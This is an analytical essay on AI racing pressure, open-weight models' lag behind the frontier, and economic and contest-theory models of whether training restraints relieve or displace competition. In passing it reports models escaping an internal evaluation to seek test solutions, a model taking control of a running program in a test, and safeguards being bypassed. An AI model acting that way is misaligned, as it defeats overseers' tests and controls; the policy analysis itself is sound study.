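# Frontier racing pressure and whether restraining AI training relieves it

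## Racing pressure, training restraint and public near-frontier models

A handful of companies, most of them American or Chinese, build the most capable artificial intelligence models. These models, including those not yet released, are the frontier. Racing pressure is the incentive for companies near the frontier to move faster and spend less on safety because a rival may get ahead. If one company spends a month on safety effort (testing, security, safeguards, and alignment, which means making a model do what its developers intend), a rival can spend that month on something else. One proposed remedy is a training restraint, an agreed limit on, or delay of, the training of models more capable than today's best. This remedy may not work, because models only a few months behind the frontier are already public, meaning that anyone can download their weights, the numbers that training adjusts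 and that make up the finished model.

Anthropic, an American company, and Moonshot AI, a Chinese one, are two such competitors. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 at the start of September 2026 and keeps its weights private. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared the two models on an index that puts older and newer models on one scale, and found that Kimi had reached Fable 5.1's level 64 days after Anthropic did. By December 3, Anthropic had released Fable 5.2, which scored 368 points to Kimi's 337.

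Now suppose the two had agreed on September 1 to train nothing stronger than Fable 5.1. Moonshot could still have drawn level in November. Anthropic might have spent the autumn testing more carefully, since no stronger Kimi was on the way. Or it might have put the same engineers to work making Fable 5.1 cheaper, faster and better at long jobs, because its customers would soon have an equal model that they could run for the cost of the computation. That second story is displacement, the movement of competitive effort from a restrained activity to one left free. (Whether Fable 5.2 would exist at all depends on what the agreement counted as training, which turns out to be a large part of the problem.)

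### What feeds the pressure

Definitions of AI racing often combine the incentive to race with its results. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which polled 272 experts, defines racing as developers or state-like actors building and deploying quickly for advantage, and so raising the risk of releasing unsafe systems. But a company can feel the pressure to race without acting on it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that liability, coordination and the commercial value of a reliable product all counteract that pressure.

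Developers race partly because the leader gains revenue and perhaps a head start on the next model. Public models reduce that gain. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and multi-step tasks that took Anthropic past $65 billion in annualized revenue. It is hard to say whether this eases the pressure. A smaller gain gives developers less reason to race, but one that lasts only three months also gives them a reason to release models sooner.

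A company that falls far enough behind may lose the customers, investors and staff it would need to catch up, so it may take greater risks. In the laboratory game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who trailed were more likely to choose the Unsafe option. A restraint that stopped only models more capable than today's best would reduce these losses, since trailing companies could keep catching up. But it would also shrink the leader's advantage, which is one reason a leader might not sign.

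A large cyberattack, or a model that escapes its developers' control, would hurt people with no stake in the company that built the model. A company that counts only its own share of that harm will accept more risk than society as a whole would. Even a monopolist would do this, but rivals make the problem worse, because a company that slows down alone does not reduce the danger its rivals create.

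*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) presents an economic model that splits what it calls the racing hurdle into two parts. The shared hazard comes from the contest itself. Discounting is the ordinary preference for getting money sooner rather than later. It would hurry even a company with no competitors, and no agreement among competitors can remove it.

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies signed a statement that every company and every country is under pressure not to slow down alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The signatories did not agree on much beyond that. Danny Sawyer of Google called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed because he would rather have a plan than panic. The signatories argue for a restraint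 that binds every competitor at once, rather than one that a single company or country adopts alone.

### Where safety effort can be cut

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race can take calendar time, people and money away from alignment work. Where the cuts fall depends on how developers make a model.

Pretraining is the first stage of training and has usually been the largest. Over weeks or months, the model learns to predict text and other data, and picks up most of its general knowledge. Safety work at this stage means filtering dangerous material out of the data, guarding the weights against theft, and testing partly trained versions for unexpected abilities. A company in a hurry can skip the filtering and test the model only after pretraining ends.

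Post-training turns the predictor into something useful. Developers train it on examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training took about 5 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computation in early 2024 and would take 55 percent by late 2026, while pretraining fell from 67 percent to 7. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training. Kumari's *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (2026) reports that on an Anthropic test that asks a model to seize control of a running program, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4 percent of 100 tasks and GLM-5.2 in none.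 Models also learn to refuse dangerous requests during post-training, so safety and capability work use the same staff and chips, and a developer can easily cut the safety work in ways that are hard for outsiders to see.

Developers then add tools and scaffolding, the software around the model that lets it search the web, run code, keep notes and hand parts of a job to copies of itself. This software doesn't change the model's weights. A hurried team leaves out tedious safeguards such as narrow permissions, a sealed test environment and logs that someone reads.

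Internal deployment is a company's use of a model for its own work, before public release or without one. The model may write code or run experiments for its successor, which makes this stage valuable in a race, and outsiders see almost nothing of it. Safety effort here means monitoring the model and limiting what it can access. A model can do damage well before customers use it. According to OpenAI, as summarized by The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model escaped an internal evaluation through an unknown software flaw and targeted Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because they inferred it might have the test's solutions.

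Most people associate racing pressure with the release stage. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, describe race dynamics as pressure to deploy before adequate safety testing. A company chooses how long to test, whom to let in, and what filters to run. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, which it calls the first model able to build sophisticated cyber exploits from end to end on its own, only to trusted defenders. Z.ai also began by giving GLM-5.3 to selected security partners, as Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), but by the end of September its weights were public. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, used simple techniques to get past its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, so their comparison with Anthropic's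 own models deserves some caution. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, also explains that users with a model's weights can often undo its training to refuse, and that a developer who publishes weights permanently loses the power to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model.

Inference means running the finished model. Using more computation per task, through longer reasoning or more attempts, can raise performance without more training. AISI let models use up to 100 million tokens (fragments of words) on each attempt at a simulated attack on a company network, at roughly $85 a run for Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 for GLM-5.2. Filters and monitoring add cost and delay to every answer, so whoever runs the model is always tempted to trim them.

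### What a restraint can bind

An agreement could cap computation, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training. Big runs need many chips and a lot of power, which makes them easier to detect than a clever idea. But the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls over time. Epoch AI, a research organization, combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It gives GPT-5, released in August 2025, a score of 150 and estimates that its training took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored 148 with 5.8 × 10²⁴, about an eleventh as much. Epoch AI marks the GPT-5 estimate as speculative, but even if it is several times too high, a cap a little below the computation used for GPT-5 would have allowed Kimi K2.5. An agreement would also have to state whether post-training counts toward the cap. If the SemiAnalysis projection holds,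 a cap on pretraining alone would now cover about 7 percent of the two leading American companies' computation.

A training restraint could also cap measured capability, barring models that score above a given level or can perform a given dangerous task. This is closer to what people are worried about, but developers learn a model's score only after they have trained some version of it, and the scores are imprecise. Epoch AI's range for GPT-5 runs from 146 to 158, and its range for GPT-5.5, released eight months later, starts at 155. A company near the cap could dispute whether its model exceeded it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a game-theoretic paper, instead measures how far the frontier is above a safety threshold that rises as alignment research and institutions improve. That fits the purpose better but is even harder to measure.

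The simplest restraint is a ban on new frontier training for a set number of months. Checking compliance still requires a view of what goes on in the data centers, but nobody has to agree on a score. The length of the pause can also be compared directly with the lead over rivals, since both are measured in time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that American companies can slow down by no more than their lead over projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party. Qian quotes and criticizes this passage, complaining that nobody she asked in Washington could tell her how large a lead would be enough.

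### How far behind the public models are

The usual estimate is that the best open-weight models (those with downloadable weights) trail the leading model by about four months. Epoch AI calculated this as the average daily gap from January 1 to May 28, 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The gap is the time since that date. The average was three months for the period from 2023 to October 2025.

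This rule is generous because an open model counts as level if it wins in at least 5 percent of the statistical resamplings, even if it is probably worse. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score, the lag became six months. A cruder calculation gives almost seven months, since the average difference in score was 8 points and Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has gained 14 points a year since September 2024. Four months is therefore the low end of what these data support.

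Even the higher estimates of the gap may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune harder for the public ones. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though it also warns that private testers often run open models through outside hosting services that may degrade them, which would exaggerate the gap. In addition, Epoch AI can score only models with enough public results, and leading companies sometimes hold back their best models.

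On cyber tasks alone, AISI found open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier in mid-2026, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2 matched models four months older on 70 short tasks, but on the simulated network attack it matched only Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI draws no conclusion about other abilities, and even within cyber the gap varies by test. On ExploitBench, which uses flaws in the Chrome browser's V8 engine, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview, announced four months earlier, succeeded in 56, according to Kumari. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's broader cyber index. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at launch by Raschka's general measure, but a joint British and American evaluation found it far behind the leading American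 models on offensive cyber, as The Decoder reported in *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

The lag between public models and the frontier grows between open releases and shrinks with each one. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released and 93 days behind a month later. If the frontier were frozen, the lag would only shrink, at least until public models caught up. Passing the frontier would be harder, because developers could no longer copy some ability from a stronger model by training on its outputs.

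### Relief, full displacement, partial displacement

If an agreement to restrain training relieved racing pressure, companies would test for longer before each release and move staff and computation toward safety, without speeding up the activities the agreement left unrestricted.

Under full displacement, all the effort that restraint removes from training would go elsewhere. Capability would keep rising at roughly its old rate through post-training, scaffolding and inference, or new products and price cuts would come faster. Either way, testing time per release would stay flat or fall.

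Partial displacement is the intermediate case, in which progress slows but doesn't stop, and safety effort rises at some stages and falls at others. A company might test its frozen flagship model thoroughly but rush out the tools that run on it. This outcome most needs to be quantified, because the right agreement depends on how much racing pressure is displaced.

Those numbers will be hard to get. At 14 points a year, the ECI would rise about 7 points during a six-month restraint with full displacement, and not at all if the restraint held capability still. Epoch AI's range for GPT-5 alone is 11 points wide. Comparing two models directly is more precise, but half a year of index scores could easily fail to distinguish the two outcomes. A model that finished training before the restraint but was released after it would also look like displacement, and a chip shortage at a company would look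 like relief.

Capability scores would not show whether restraint relieves racing pressure, because a company whose scores have stopped rising can still cut its safety testing. The relevant evidence would be safety effort, which companies mostly keep private. Outsiders can see some signs of it, such as the time between the end of training and release, how many weeks independent testers get with a model, and whether safeguards remain after the next price cut. Using any of these would require a record from before the restraint for comparison.

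## Models of why rivals go faster than they would jointly choose

Economic models can isolate the features of a race that make companies hurry, and so the features a restraint would have to change, but they cannot replace records of what companies spend on safety.

### Winning by skipping precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) modeled the problem when the race was still hypothetical. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, set at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of precaution s between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, so when e is 1 a team considers a rival's success as bad as a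 disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that trims its precautions by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse/μ. But with n teams in the race it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier by ε, which costs it ε/n. Gain and cost cancel when

s = μ/(en)

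or at full precaution, if the formula gives more than 1. At that point no team can do better by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs, which economists call a Nash equilibrium.

With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams each take half of full precautions, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, each takes a fifth of full precautions, and the chance rises to 80 percent. A team in a crowded field rarely wins, so it gives up little by making its own victory more dangerous. Hostility matters as much as the number of teams. If the two teams minded losing only half as much (e = 0.5), they would take full precautions.

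Now suppose every team can see every other team's capability. The leader has to worry only about the runner-up, which trails by some gap Δ. If the leader takes precautions s, the runner-up could overtake it by cutting its own precautions to just under s − Δ. Overtaking would be worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up therefore holds back as long as s is at most Δ/e, and the leader sets its precautions at that level. If e is 1 and the lead is 0.2, the leader takes a fifth of full precautions and runs an 80 percent risk of disaster. Averaged over the random leads, two teams with μ and e at 1 cause a disaster 67 percent of the time, up from 50 percent when they knew no team's capability.

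In this model, a close second-place team endangers everyone, and the danger is greater because the leader knows how close that team is. This seems relevant to a market where a public model drew level with Fable 5.1 in 64 days, but nobody knows how to convert 64 days into a value of Δ. The result also has exceptions. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than shortcuts, adding teams makes the race safer, because only weak teams take shortcuts and a weak team is unlikely to beat many rivals.

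### The price of one more month

Armstrong's teams choose their precautions once, whereas companies in the economic model of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* choose a speed. The model covers a "takeoff period", from the first AI that can automate machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company divides its computation among customers, capability research and safety research. The hazard is the monthly rate at which a catastrophe, such as loss of control over AI, might occur. If H is the total hazard over the period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so a probability of 75 percent corresponds to an H of about 1.39.

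Safety research adds to knowledge every month, and that knowledge lowers the hazard of every later model. A company that slows down therefore knows more when it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends more months exposed to the hazard of the models it already has. V, the value of a month, is the net amount by which one more month of delay lowers H.

A company that gets through the period without catastrophe keeps a business worth B. One company also wins a prize, Π, for commercial leadership. Each month of head start multiplies a company's odds of beating a given rival by e^κ, where κ measures how much being early matters.

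If one of N evenly matched companies finishes a month later, its delay lowers H by V/N, because its own models account for only 1/N of the industry's hazard.

A company that delays by a month loses a share r of its expected value, where r is the monthly discount rate, because its profits come later. It also becomes less likely to win the prize. If N companies are level, each wins with probability 1/N, and a month's delay lowers that probability by κ(N − 1)/N². As a share of the company's expected value, this second loss is κ(N − 1)π/N, where π is the prize's share of the whole industry's value.

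The company accepts the month only if V/N covers both losses. Multiplying through by N gives the racing condition:

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Now suppose a common rule delays every company by the same month. H falls by the full V. Nobody gains ground, and the prize goes to somebody just as it would have. The only cost left is the later arrival of profits, so the condition is

V ≥ r

The paper's main scenario has three companies, with r at 0.25 percent a month (3 percent a year), κ at 0.075 and π at one half. The racing hurdle is about 8.3 percent a month, 33 times the common rule's 0.25 percent. It is the sum of 0.25 percent for discounting, 0.50 percent because each company counts only a third of the hazard it adds, and 7.5 percent for the prize.

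In terms of risk, a month's delay by all three companies at racing speed would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 73 percent. A company deciding alone stops slowing down at that point. A common rule would keep slowing the companies until another month lowered H by only 0.0025. Since V falls as companies slow (over the range that matters in this scenario), the lower threshold means a much longer takeoff.

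| Arrangement | Computation spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing companies | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three companies, prize unrelated to speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Two racing companies | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
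| Four or five racing companies | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The common rule cuts research by a factor of about 800 but makes the takeoff less than four times as long, because computation doubles every six months whatever the companies do. By month 69 they own nearly 3,000 times what they started with. Reaching the 6 percent risk also requires them to hold back for more than four extra years. A rule that allows one year of delay leaves the risk at 47 percent, which is probably the better comparison for a pause of several months.

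If one company cuts its research to the common-rule level and nobody else has to, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50 percent to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, and this reduction is 27 percent of what the same rule achieves when it binds all three. Milder restraint achieves about the same fraction. A company that cuts to 10 percent research on its own achieves 30 percent of the reduction that a common 10 percent rule would.

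The rivals slow down because one competitor has almost no chance of winning, which improves their own odds and leaves them less to gain from improving those odds further. When the companies are nearly level, rivals respond to a little restraint by slowing down if the prize is more than three times B and by speeding up if it is less. In the main scenario, the prize is exactly three times B. A voluntary pledge to follow the common rule would not last, because each company would profit by speeding up again.

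### Where the numbers come from

Nobody measured these inputs. The 18 months, the 75 percent and the three companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the 50 percent research share is an assumption. κ is whatever value makes racing companies choose 50 percent. The calculation therefore cannot show how strongly the prize drives real companies. It assumes that companies put half their computation into research, and it attributes to the prize the part of that share that discounting and shared hazard can't explain.

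A full-speed risk of 75 percent is also a pessimistic assumption. Surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5 to 10 percent for catastrophe from AI, although those estimates don't assume a takeoff at full speed. If full-speed risk is 25 percent, the racing hurdle drops to 1.7 percent a month, about seven times the common rule's, and racing adds 21 percentage points of risk instead of 69. If it is below about 12 percent, discounting and shared hazard are enough to push companies past 50 percent research without the prize.

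How much of the extra risk comes from the prize depends on which cause one removes first. If the prize stops depending on speed, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 12, which is 63 of the 69 points that a common rule would remove. If each company instead counts all the hazard its own research adds, the probability falls to 33 percent, and the prize accounts for only the remaining 27 points. The two causes multiply each other, because a company that counts a third of the hazard behaves as though every private gain from speed, including the prize, were three times as large. Averaged over both orders, the prize accounts for 65 percent of the extra risk, or 44 percent in the scenario with 25 percent risk. So liability law, which would make companies count more of the harm they cause, might achieve a good part of the reduction in risk that a common rule would.

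κ cannot be fitted when takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, because no value leads racing companies to settle on 50 percent research. A shorter takeoff packs the same danger into fewer months, so each month spent near a dangerous model is riskier and there is more to gain from hurrying through. At racing speed in an 18-month takeoff, a month's delay lowers H by 10.8 percent through added knowledge and raises it by 2.6 percent through added exposure. In a nine-month takeoff, the figures are 11.0 and 6.4 percent. With κ kept at 0.075, companies still race, putting all computation not reserved for safety into research, but the split between prize and shared hazard is no longer tied to the 50 percent assumption. The AI Futures Project's median forecasts for this period range from 9 to 18 months, so a short takeoff is a realistic possibility.

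Companies in this model also cannot cut safety research, which stays at 5 percent of computation unless a rule raises that share. When a rule does, racing companies respond with more capability research. The model therefore describes how racing pressure makes companies hurry, but leaves out how it makes them cut corners on safety, which Armstrong and colleagues made central.

### Companies that watch and respond

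In both models, competitors make one choice and stick to it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two companies can instead change speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). The safety threshold rises at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the better of the two companies' models is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster could permanently end both companies' profits, and it may become more likely as the distance grows. Each company's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both companies earn more when they advance together.

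The paper compares racing, in which both companies go at full speed forever, with pacing. Under pacing, companies tied at the threshold move up with it at speed g. If one is behind, it races to catch up while the leader decides whether to wait. Which pattern can last depends on the "effective hazard", the constant rate of disaster at which a race from the threshold would have the same value as it does under the model's changing danger.

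If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the extra profit growth that both companies get by racing together instead of pacing together, the danger is too small to outweigh that gain and only racing is an equilibrium. If the hazard is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not, because a company does better by holding at the threshold for a while even when its rival never slows down. Between the two values, both racing and pacing are equilibria.

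In the paper's example, g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, which puts the boundaries at 0.5 and 1.0. The effective hazard is 0.9, so either pattern can last. From a tie at the threshold, pacing gives each company about 16 percent more than racing. But a company with a small lead, facing a rival that will race no matter what, gets 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit if it slows until the rival catches up and then races, and 0.3448 if it races from the start. It therefore races from the start for a gain of 1.5 percent, and both companies end up worse off than if each had expected the other to stop.

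The companies clearly go faster than they would jointly choose only in this middle range. When the danger is low, they earn more by racing together than by pacing together, so they would gain nothing from an agreement to slow down. Any case for restraint would then rest on harm to everyone else, which this model leaves out of the companies' payoffs.

The paper also gives more reason to expect voluntary restraint to work than the takeoff model does. In the middle range, companies can keep to a slower pace without a regulator, on the understanding that both will race forever once either breaks away. Companies in the takeoff model can't make this threat because they set their research shares once and cannot react. Whether a pledge can hold therefore depends heavily on how quickly rivals notice a breach and how readily they respond.

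Pacing is easier to sustain when safety work advances faster, when disaster is more likely, or when companies are more patient. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9 with α and β unchanged, the boundaries fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so a much smaller danger is enough to sustain restraint. Alignment research would then both reduce the danger and make rivals more willing to wait for safety work to advance. But if the frontier is already far above the threshold, waiting means so much lost growth and continued exposure to danger that the leader keeps going. A leader that does wait has to let its rival catch up.

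All of this assumes that each company can see what the other has built. The paper then adds a delay, L, between developing a model internally and deploying it, and rivals see only what a company deploys. A company that secretly breaks a pacing arrangement can race for all of L before its rival notices, which gives it a lead of L(1 − g). If safety advances at half of full speed and the delay is four months, the company that cheats gains a lead worth two months of full-speed progress. Its rival never closes the gap because it can't go faster than full speed. In the middle range, when the hazard never rises above the upper boundary, pacing lasts only if the delay is below some limit. If the effective hazard is high enough, pacing survives any delay. Independent evaluators who report on unreleased models would shorten the delay and make restraint easier to maintain.

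This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that teams run greater risks when they know more about one another. But rivals use that knowledge differently in the two cases. In a one-off race, a leader uses it to work out how little caution will still win. When rivals can keep reacting to one another, they use it to catch cheating, and the fear of getting caught deters them. An agreement would need to help companies catch cheating without helping leaders judge how much caution they can drop, so it may matter whether inspectors tell companies exactly how far ahead they are or only whether a rival has broken the rules.

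### More rivals or fewer

Adding competitors to the takeoff model raises the racing hurdle from 5.0 percent a month with two companies to 8.3 with three and 10.6 with four. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion with a different model. In it, firms divide limited resources between safety and speed, and speed improves a firm's chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can match people across a wide range of mental work. The takeoff model gives each new company its own computation, while this one keeps the industry's total fixed. Dividing that total among more firms shifts more of it from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

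There is also a critical number of firms above which the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative, but firms still race. In UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago policy school's account of the research, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm even if it dropped out, so it might as well stay in the race and hope to win.

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but its effect on danger reverses at the critical number of firms. With only a few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because firms put some of them into safety. A cap on computation might therefore make AGI more dangerous in a concentrated industry, even while slowing the industry down. UChicago Harris also reports that when one firm credibly commits to going slower, its rivals should slow down too, possibly leaving everyone better off. In the takeoff model, rivals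 slow partway in the main scenario and speed up in some others, so how well unilateral restraint works depends on untested assumptions about the prize.

About a year earlier, one of the three economists had reached a different conclusion about the number of competitors. In Polborn (2025), which opens with the rival American and German atomic projects of 1942, the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and each additional one makes the players less reckless. All players settle on the same level of activity even if they value winning differently, and only the most reckless player determines which levels can last. The models therefore disagree about whether a fifth competitor makes things worse, and they give a regulator more reason to worry about a second competitor than a fifth.

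Competition can also make companies too slow. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study when companies deploy an AI system whose safety is uncertain, and compare the result with what would maximize the companies' joint profits. A first-mover advantage can lead companies to deploy too early, and this is more likely when their technologies are alike. But companies may instead wait to learn from a rival's experience, so that too few enter the market.

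### Speed as the only way to win

When companies race in these models, it is because they gain from being ahead while others bear much of the harm from a disaster. Reducing either that gain or the share of harm that falls on others slows them down. A rule that binds every competitor also slows the race more than one company's restraint does, except when the danger is so great that companies would slow down without any agreement.

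The racing models also share a narrow definition of winning. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the team with the highest capability minus precaution wins. In the takeoff model, the odds of winning depend only on when each competitor arrives. Profits in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* depend only on the two companies' capabilities, and the firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues can spend only on speed or safety. In none of these models can a company take customers from a rival by offering a lower price, a better tool or faster service.

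A common rule works so well in the takeoff model partly because companies cannot shift their competition to something the rule leaves unrestricted. The rule restricts all capability research, and once that has nearly stopped, they have nothing left to compete over. Almost 95 percent of each company's computation still serves customers, but in the model this brings the company no revenue and takes nothing from its rivals.

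## Models of where competition goes when only training is limited

An agreement that limited only training would leave companies free to compete on price, tools, speed and anything else they can get out of existing models. Contest theory, the branch of economics that studies rivals who spend money to improve their odds of winning something, models this situation. The outcome in its models depends mainly on whether rivals can win the same prize through the unrestricted activity instead of the restricted one.

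### One prize or two

The following example uses invented numbers to show the mechanism. Two equally capable firms compete for a frontier prize worth 100, which goes to the firm with the stronger model, and a market prize worth 60, which goes to the firm with the more popular product. In the standard contest, which the economist Gordon Tullock devised, a firm's chance of winning a prize equals its share of everything spent on that prize. A firm that spends x against a rival's y on a prize worth V expects to make

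V × x/(x + y) − x

A firm does best when one more unit of spending adds exactly one unit of expected winnings. This happens when V × y/(x + y)² = 1, where V is the prize, x is the firm's spending and y is its rival's. Equal firms spend the same amount, so x = y = V/4. Each firm therefore spends 25 on training, where the prize is 100, and 15 on its product, where the prize is 60. It expects to win half of the total of 160, or 80, which leaves 40 after subtracting the 40 it spent.

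Now suppose an agreement caps each firm's training spending at 5. If the prizes are separate, neither firm has a reason to spend more on its product, because that could still win only the market prize. Each firm's total spending falls from 40 to 20, and its expected profit rises to 60.

Suppose instead that there is a single prize of 160, and that a unit spent on the product improves a firm's odds exactly as much as a unit spent on training. Each firm again spends a quarter of the prize, or 40, and might again split it into 25 for training and 15 for the product. When the cap cuts training spending by 20, the firm moves all 20 into its product, raising product spending from 15 to 35. Displacement is full, so each firm's total spending and expected profit both stay at 40.

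Real AI companies probably compete for both kinds of prize. The company with the strongest model gets a head start in using AI to build the next AI, and a company couldn't win that by discounting an older model. An office buying a coding assistant also cares about price and reliability, so a company could win its business with a stronger model or with a cheaper or more reliable one. If that is right, restraining training would relieve the pressure to gain the head start but redirect much of the pressure to win customers toward price and reliability. It is hard to say how large each pressure is.

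The example also leaves out safety. A firm that saves 20 could spend it on testing or pay it to shareholders, and nothing in the contest determines which.

### When products are an imperfect substitute

*Additive multi-effort contests* (Hausken, 2020) analyzes contests in which the effects of a firm's several activities add up, and each activity has its own cost and effectiveness. If every activity has constant returns, meaning that twice the spending has twice the effect, a firm uses only the activity that gives it the most effect for its money.

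Suppose the two firms in the example compete for one prize of 160, and product spending is half as effective as training. Without a cap, both firms would put all 40 into training. With training capped at 5, each would put 30 into its product. Each firm would therefore move 30 of the 35 units cut from training into even this poor substitute, where they would have only as much effect as 15 units of training. If product spending is d times as effective as training, each firm spends 40 − 5/d on its product, or nothing when d is one eighth or less.

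Firms spread their money over several activities when returns diminish. In an example where a firm's total effect is the square root of its training spending plus the square root of its product spending, every firm spends 10 on each activity without a cap. Capping training at 5 raises product spending to about 12.2, so a little under half of the lost training spending moves to products.

A cap on training can make firms spend more overall. Hausken finds that when one activity has constant returns and the others have diminishing returns, having more activities lets firms compete more cheaply and keep more of the prize. Removing an activity has the opposite effect. Suppose a firm's competitive effect equals its product spending plus 8 times the square root of its training spending, and each firm spends 16 on training and 8 on its product when there is no cap. With training capped at 5, product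 spending rises to 22.1 and total spending rises from 24 to 27.1, because the cap rules out training that was the cheaper way to compete. Spending could rise in a similar way if companies replaced training with large amounts of computation on every answer.

### When a product needs a good model

Products and training may also be complements. Few people will pay for a polished product built on a weak model, and a strong model that nobody can conveniently use won't sell either. Arbatskaya and Mialon (2010), in *Multi-activity contests*, therefore multiply a firm's efforts together, after raising each to a power, α, that reflects how much the activity matters. Each firm's spending on an activity is then

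α × V × p(1 − p)

where p is either firm's chance of winning (the formula gives the same answer for both).

When two equal firms compete for a single prize of 160, with an α of 5/8 for training and 3/8 for products, each spends 25 on training and 15 on products. If a cap holds both firms' training at 5, each still spends 15 on products, because equal training cancels out of their odds and products matter as much as before. A single prize therefore isn't enough to cause displacement. The unrestricted activity also has to be able to replace the restricted one.

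This changes if the firms are unequal. Arbatskaya and Mialon prove that restricting one activity raises total effort on the others if and only if it makes the contest more even. Suppose one firm is so much better at training that it has a 75 percent chance of winning. Each firm then spends 11.25 on its product, because the leader is fairly safe and its rival is unlikely to catch up. If a cap is tight enough to make both firms train the same amount, and their products are equally good, each has an even chance of winning and spends 15 on its product.

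A training restraint would lead firms to spend more on products if the leader owed its position to training. It could have the opposite effect when a startup with an excellent model and few customers competes with a large company that already has a sales network. Without its advantage in training, the startup would be less likely to win, and both firms would spend less on products.

Arbatskaya and Mialon find that two firms about equally good at an activity are both better off if neither can use it. But each firm still gains from secretly breaking an agreement not to use it if the activity is cheap enough. In the example with a cap of 5, the first extra unit of training adds about 5 units of expected winnings, whether the prizes are separate or the activities multiply. With a cap of 2.5, it would add about 10. If products are a perfect substitute for training, the extra unit adds only 1,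 which is what it costs. In these models, companies find a training restraint easiest to keep when it reduces competition least.

Firms may also spend less if they can see what their rivals have already done. *Dynamic Multiactivity Contests* (Arbatskaya and Mialon, 2010) divides competition into long-run effort followed by short-run effort. In this model, total spending is always lower if firms see each other's long-run effort before choosing their short-run effort. If training is the long-run effort and products are the short-run one, disclosing training runs could reduce competition even without a cap.

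### What a short lead is worth

So far, the prizes have had fixed values. Public near-frontier models could change those values by limiting how long a company stays ahead.

The takeoff model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* gives a rough idea of what a lead is worth. With κ, the model's measure of how much being early matters, at 0.075, a company that is t months ahead of two level rivals wins the prize with probability

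e^(0.075t) / (e^(0.075t) + 2)

If three companies are level, each has a 33 percent chance. A year's lead raises the leader's chance to 55 percent. A four-month lead, Epoch AI's estimate of how far public models trail the frontier, raises it only to about 40 percent. These percentages are not measurements, because they depend on the fitted κ.

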